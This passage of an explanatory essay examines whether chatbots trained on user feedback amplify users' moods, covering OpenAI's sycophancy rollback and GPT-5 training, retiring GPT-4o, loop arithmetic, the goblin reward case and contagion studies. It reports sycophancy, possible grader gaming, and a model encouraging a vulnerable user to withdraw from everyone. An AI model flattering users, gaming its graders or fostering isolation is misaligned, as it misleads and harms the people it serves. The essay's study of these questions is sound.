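Users may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it when it is repeated. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, so Fortune's reporter could have approved of every early compliment and still disliked the pattern they formed. This fits OpenAI's complaint about short-term feedback. An average can also look good while a few people are harmed.

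We should also be a little careful about the backlash, because people who post complaints on social media aren't a random sample of 500 million users, and OpenAI's accounts include no ratings from that weekend. Most users may still have preferred HH when the company withdrew it. If so, the A/B test had measured users' preferences correctly, and OpenAI was wrong to treat those preferences as enough to show that HH was a good model.

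Accounts differ on how much warning OpenAI had. The company wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

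### Training against flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with personality block a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use and made those scores part of the training reward. According to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The announcement also describes GPT-5 as less effusive, with fewer unnecessary emojis, so b may have fallen too.

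OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the slower reasoning version. In early A/B tests with real users, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying ones.

These are large drops, and the live results are more convincing than those on provocative prompts, but both come from the company's own grading. If the graders used for testing resembled those used in training, GPT-5 may have learned to score well with the graders as well as to flatter people less. The company compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, so the results don't show how it compares with HH. According to Hindustan Times, GPT-5 was also among the 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' study, and those models on average endorsed users' conduct far more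 often than humans did.

OpenAI continued to learn from users' reactions. GPT-5 includes a router that selects which of several models answers a message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as which replies people prefer and when they switch models.

### The fight over GPT-4o

In its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI warned that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, and many users found the new model cold. Just over 24 hours later, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back, Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*.

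OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the change made phrases like "good question" and "great start" more common in its replies. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That may be true, but outsiders have reason to check, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer also made them agree more with users' false beliefs.

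Users' complaints led OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering in April and warmer in August. Staff read the complaints and made both changes without needing a reward model. The two groups who complained may have been mostly different people, and neither necessarily represented the average user.

OpenAI continued to pursue both safety and engagement that autumn. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" the same month because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

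GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who missed its warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

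Low use may not have been OpenAI's only reason for retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder relays a report that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. A judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. But retiring a model can also affect users' moods, even if its replacement is safer. One user, Brandon Estrella, who said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, cried when he heard that OpenAI was withdrawing it.

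By June 2026, Anthropic said it had further reduced sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.8, and Google said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. Still, in an April 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists cited by Hindustan Times, 68% said their patients felt validated by chatbots, and 15% reported patients who had developed distorted thinking or delusions. The survey covers people already in treatment and doesn't show that chatbots caused those problems, but it suggests that validation by chatbots outlasted GPT-4o.

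| Signal | Change in tone | What was not measured |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot: the user answers at all | More controversial, perhaps less friendly | How users would have answered the selected replies, or felt about them |
| BlenderBot: the user answers joyfully | Less controversial, perhaps friendlier | Whether users became happier, or whether the chatbot avoided serious subjects |
| Meta AI: the user leaves a heart | More positive, with more farewells | Users' mood, and whether replies followed it more closely |
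| GPT-4o: thumbs ratings, alongside other changes | More flattering and, by OpenAI's account, more likely to fuel anger | The separate effect of the thumbs signal, and how much users' anger changed |

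## Could the effect build up across many users and model versions?

The effect could build up, though probably not without limit. A chatbot that mirrors its users even weakly could strengthen a lasting collective mood and make a passing one fade more slowly. A mood would keep growing by itself from week to week only if chatbots influenced people far more than the trials have found. Nobody has followed a mood through several versions of a deployed chatbot, so this answer relies on arithmetic and related research, such as work on how people judge faces and why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often.

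### A mood that lasts another week

The formula for reply tone becomes a loop once we add what the replies do to users:

next mood = d × mood + k × reply tone + outside events

reply tone = b + s × mood

Mood here is the average across users, on the scale from −10 to +10, and each step is a week. The share of a mood that survives into the next week by itself is d, and k is how far users' mood moves when the reply's tone moves by one point. Putting the second line into the first gives

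next mood = (d + k × s) × mood + k × b + outside events

So mirroring adds k × s to the share of a mood that survives.

Nobody has measured d or k for a population of chatbot users, so this example uses invented values of d = 0.5, k = 0.1 and b = 0. Suppose the frozen accounts push the bank's customers to −6 for one week, and then the bank fixes the problem.

| Tone response (s) | Mood one week later | Mood four weeks later | Multiplier for a lasting event |
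|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −0.4 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | −3.5 | −0.7 | 2.38 |
| 1.2 | −3.7 | −0.9 | 2.63 |

The last column covers a problem that persists. If the accounts stay frozen and lower the customers' mood by one point every week, the mood falls until the amount of the drop that fades each week equals the new one-point push. The total drop then stays at the size of the weekly push times 1 / (1 − d − k × s).

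That multiplier is 2 even when the chatbot ignores mood, because half of last week's anger is still there when this week's arrives. Mirroring by the chatbot raises the multiplier above 2 by 19% at s = 0.8 and by 32% at s = 1.2. A chatbot with s = 0.8 always replies more mildly than its users write, but it still amplifies their mood compared with a chatbot that doesn't mirror.

Runaway growth starts when d + k × s reaches 1, rather than when s itself passes 1. With these numbers, s would have to be 5, so a mildly grumpy message at −2 would get a reply as furious as the scale allows.

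The 19% figure is hypothetical. If s were 0.113, the slope for anger in the Reddit screenshots, the multiplier would be 2.05. The trials also found small and brief effects on mood, so k may well be below 0.1. But the multiplier depends heavily on how slowly moods fade. If 90% of a mood remained after each week, the multiplier would be 10 without mirroring and 50 at s = 0.8.

### When faces start to look sadder

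Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to running such a loop in a laboratory. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first block of trials, before people had much practice.

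The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly split. The classifier labeled 65% of them "more sad."

Finally, they showed the classifier's answers to 50 new people, who had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time on their own. In each of 300 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that array, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. Participants had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it on their own.

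The jump from 53% to 65% seems to have come from noise in the human answers, which were correct only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct labels but switched 3% of them to create a slight tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt without amplifying it. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every array as sad. That makes sense, because if the labels carry no information about the faces, the best strategy is always to give the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time.

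Users' ratings are noisy too, so something similar could happen with mood, depending on the kind of training. A chatbot that imitates example replies doesn't have to pick one answer, as a classifier does, so it can in principle reproduce a 53–47 mix. Training on a reward is more likely to exaggerate a slight majority, as it did in the example where a 60–40 preference became 98–2.

Groups made up only of people didn't amplify the bias. A second group watched the first group's answers, then judged new arrays and said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from 53%. A third group barely changed after seeing the second group's answers, going from 50.6% to 51.5%.

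Part of the difference came from the AI label. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers passed off people's answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements, and their own bias grew over the session. Their bias also grew when the researchers passed off the classifier as a person, but less than when it was labeled as an AI. So people learned more from the AI partly because its answers were more consistently biased and partly because they believed it was an AI.

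In a separate task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. An accurate algorithm made them more accurate, so a loop like this doesn't have to make people's judgments worse. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence was the same.

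The experiment is only distantly related to chatbots and collective mood. The AI classified images rather than writing text. Participants judged the emotion in other people's faces, and someone can learn to call faces sad while feeling cheerful. The researchers also ran the loop only once, without retraining the classifier on the final group's answers. If they had retrained it, the bias might have grown again or levelled off. They say it's unknown how long the learned bias lasts.

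*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that the feedback loop does exist in the real world, because decisions made with biased AI affect the text and feedback used to train the next model. This is plausible, but it only describes where the data goes, and measuring the resulting effect would take another experiment.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins passing from one version to the next. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and mentions of "gremlin" rose by 52%. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the investigation.

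Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that two-thirds of them came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all replies, so its replies averaged almost 80 times as many goblin mentions as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. In 76% of the datasets that staff checked, this reward gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other replies to the same task. The company applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as mentions of goblins increased in those replies during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions.

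Some of the model's replies then became example replies for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

The goblin case shows that a style rewarded for a small group of users can spread to everyone and outlast the feature that produced it. If thumbs-up ratings from angry bank customers rewarded indignation, some of it could spread the same way to users abroad who have never heard of the bank. But users' moods didn't cause the goblin habit, because OpenAI designed the reward itself. OpenAI's account also doesn't establish how much the reused replies added to the effect of reinforcement learning.

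OpenAI took longer to correct the habit than to find it. In March 2026, it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

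A rise in indignation would be harder to notice than a rise in uses of the word "goblin", which anyone can find by searching a dataset. No single word identifies a reply that is slightly too angry on the user's behalf.

### What one bad week could leave behind

We can add retraining to the loop by letting users' mood change the next version's baseline tone. Suppose the baseline shifts by half a point for every point of average mood in the training data. This number is also invented, and probably high. The bank freeze pushes customers' mood to −6, and with s at 0.8 their mood then fades as in the table. It averages about −1.2 over twelve weeks of data collection, so the next version's baseline is 0.6 lower.

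The anger has gone by the time that version comes out, but the lower baseline keeps customers' mood about 0.14 points lower than it would have been for as long as the version is in use. The next version is trained on that lower mood and lowers customers' mood by about 0.02 points. The effect then dies out over later versions.

The effect dies out because each version in this example starts from the same baseline. If each version started from the last one's tone, and training always pushed it further towards users' mood, the shift in baseline would grow by about 12% per version. This is rather a special case, because the reward would have to keep favouring gloomier replies after the chatbot had become gloomier than its users. But it shows that the outcome over many versions depends on whether something pulls the tone back to a fixed standard.

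Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion with more general mathematics. In their model, users pick their favourite from several outputs, the next version trains on those picks, and users' taste drifts towards what the model produces. If the model trains only on these picks, any output with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and users' taste settles on it. If developers mix in enough data from a fixed outside source in each round of training, the system ends up at the same balance wherever it starts.

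The effect can build slowly at first, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the chatbot writes two replies to each angry customer. When one is indignant and the other calm, customers pick the indignant one 60% of the time, and this preference never changes. The table shows the share of indignant replies if the next version simply imitates its training data and the outside data is always half indignant and half calm.

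| Versions trained so far | All data from users' picks | Half from picks, half from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 53% |
| 5 | 74% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |

A drifting taste would make the middle column climb faster, because customers who have got used to indignation would pick it more often.

The first step in either column would be easy to miss. A developer who compared each version only with the one before would see a change of a few points each time. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that recommend films or products. Tests on a fixed dataset can detect a bias in these systems but can't show how the feedback loop amplifies it over time.

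Real chatbots are closer to the right-hand column, since developers also train them on purchased, written and synthetic data. Wei and colleagues list tone as a feature that users might prefer, but their experiments used small images and news text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments don't show how much outside data a chatbot would need.

### Beliefs pile up, moods average out

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes the same kind of loop for beliefs and derives a threshold much like d + k × s = 1. Suppose N people consult one AI. The AI trusts each person to a degree λ₁, each person trusts the AI to a degree λ₂, and everyone keeps making their own observations of the truth. If N × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, the whole group becomes confident of something false.

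The effect builds up through double counting. A customer tells the chatbot that she suspects theft, the chatbot learns this from her and others like her, and it then repeats her suspicion to her as if it were independent advice. With 100 people, users' trust in the chatbot and its trust in each user only have to exceed 0.1 for the effect to grow unchecked. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* notes that having millions of users doesn't guarantee passing the threshold, because people and systems trust each individual less as the group gets larger.

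I think the most important difference between the two loops is that the number of users doesn't appear in the formula for mood. If a system treats a hundred people who are each 60% sure of something as independent witnesses, their combined evidence can look overwhelming. But a hundred customers at −6 still have an average mood of −6, so more users make a collective mood more common in the data without making it more intense.

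The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies opinions from a Reddit debating forum and had them consult an "authority", which was another copy summarising the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. The researchers had told the copies that the authority was an expert, so the simulation shows what happens when everyone defers to a summary of the group's opinions.

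Their evidence from real users is more mixed. They analysed a year of WildChat conversations from about 167,000 people and measured how varied users' moral, political and religious ideas were. At each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downwards. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, estimated variety was lower after updates in all six versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

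The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the variety of ideas dropped. An update can change what people use a chatbot for even if the new version learned nothing from them. The analysis also measured variety, not mood. But someone could repeat it on the same public data, scoring anger or joy instead. That would be one of the easier ways to test whether training chatbots on user interactions amplifies collective mood.

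Chatbots seem to influence people's vocabulary, at least. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of talks, podcasts and other recordings from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. After the launch, people made more use of words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some of that speech and writing will end up in training data. But using these words doesn't change anyone's mood, and people may copy a chatbot's words more readily than the feelings it expresses.

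### Catching a mood from other people

Before ChatGPT, two physicists used simulations to study how a bot's emotion might spread through a crowd. In *Can Human-Like Bots Control Collective Mood*, Tadić and Šuvakov (2013) simulated a chat channel, using the timing and habits of users on a real channel about the Ubuntu operating system. Each simulated user's emotion faded by 10% a minute and shifted with the messages around them. The physicists then added a bot that posted emotional messages to everyone.

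The simulated users' emotions began to shift together toward the bot's. Positive bots were slightly more effective than negative ones, and a bot that alternated between positive and negative emotions caused larger bursts of emotional messages than a steady one. The rates at which emotions faded and spread were guesses, because nobody had measured them.

*The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) first describes an experiment in which 91 participants chatted for seven minutes each with a positive, a negative and a neutral bot. Participants reported emotional changes that matched the bot's character, and used more anger-related words with the negative bot than with the positive one. The negative bot picked arguments and the positive one was supportive, so the bots differed in more than tone. When the researchers put the same bots into a simulated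 network, the simulated users formed clusters with similar emotions.

In both simulations, the bot's emotion followed a rule the researchers had set, and the bot learned nothing from the crowd. The simulations model k (the effect of replies on users) and what happens when users then affect each other. Users of a chat channel read each other's messages, but ChatGPT's users mostly talk to it alone. If a chatbot makes our bank customer angrier, her anger reaches other people only when she talks to them or posts about it.

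Posts pass on some emotion, but the effect in the best-known experiment was tiny. For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week. For some users, Facebook hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The average participant wrote around 200 words that week, so the difference was about one word every five weeks. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the other direction. The researchers counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt. Facebook also hadn't asked for specific consent, and Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in the same journal, warned that participants may not have had a proper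 chance to opt out.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found a larger effect using weather data and Facebook posts from the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days. Rain made people's posts slightly more negative, and their friends' posts in dry cities became more negative too. The researchers estimate that each extra negative post led to 1.29 more among friends, and each extra positive post to 1.75 more. If each of those negative posts had led to another 1.29, the number would have kept growing, so the figure makes more sense as a total for the day than as one step in a chain.

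Positive and negative emotions may also spread differently. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (Luo, Sornette and Lera, 2024) found that positive emotion spread three times as readily between viewers of YouTube live videos, while negative emotion lasted nearly twice as long. If chatbot users behave the same way, joy would have a higher k and anger a higher d, so a single multiplier for both would be wrong.

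### What could damp the loop

Opposite moods cancel in the average. If 400,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users are at −6 because of the bank, they lower the overall average by 0.003 points, which one country's win in a football final could easily offset. The freeze would hardly affect training that follows the average mood.

When users' opposite moods cancel out, the model's baseline tone stays steady, but its tone response, s, can still rise. This can happen if angry customers reward shared anger and happy fans reward shared joy, even though the average mood stays at zero. Cancelling also depends on everyone using the same model, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that people with different politics will use different models.

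Slow retraining limits the build-up only when moods are short-lived. Gloom about a long recession would last until the next version was released, so a model trained on gloomy conversations would be used by people who were still gloomy. Some parts of a product are also updated more often than others, such as GPT-5's router, which OpenAI trains continuously.

Filtering out furious conversations may not remove a model's habit of matching users' anger, since Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy can spread through data that shows no sign of it. Filtering would also leave the next model with less training in helping angry people.

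Other reward signals are probably the strongest brake, because a developer can design them to change s directly. In the loop with d = 0.5 and k = 0.1, reducing s from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the multiplier from 2.38 to 2.08. If the chatbot met anger with some warmth, with an s of −0.5, the multiplier would fall to 1.82, and a lasting grievance would hurt users less than if the chatbot ignored their mood. OpenAI's use of sycophancy scores in training GPT-5 shows that a company can use rewards in this way. But these signals work only while they outweigh the ones that raise s, and OpenAI thinks its thumbs ratings helped weaken them in April 2025. Carefully designed rewards can also have unintended effects, as when a reward designed for something else produced the goblins.

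A trained preference for cheerfulness, like the one Meta produced by rewarding hearts, would raise users' mood without changing the multiplier. With s at 0.8, raising b from 0 to 3 would lift mood by about 0.7 points in both good weeks and bad ones, and the multiplier would stay at 2.38. This assumes that cheerful replies improve people's mood. Someone whose rent is stuck in a frozen account may find them infuriating, in which case k would be negative for her.

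Models also tend to return to their usual tone within a conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed three models to be sarcastic or cold. As the conversation went on, the sarcastic versions became less hostile, especially with DeepSeek and GPT, and the cold versions of all three models became warmer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift away from their instructions levels off, and that reminders reduce it. If a model's usual tone is calm, returning to it would weaken mirroring in long conversations.

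That pull may be weakest for the users who need it most. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that when emotionally vulnerable users confide in a model, it often drifts from its trained assistant character. In one example, a user told Qwen 3 32B, an open model, about a traumatic experience and talked of withdrawing from everyone. The model gradually took on the role of sole companion and encouraged the user to go off-grid. When the researchers limited how far the model's internal activity could stray from its usual range, it still offered comfort but pointed the user towards other people.
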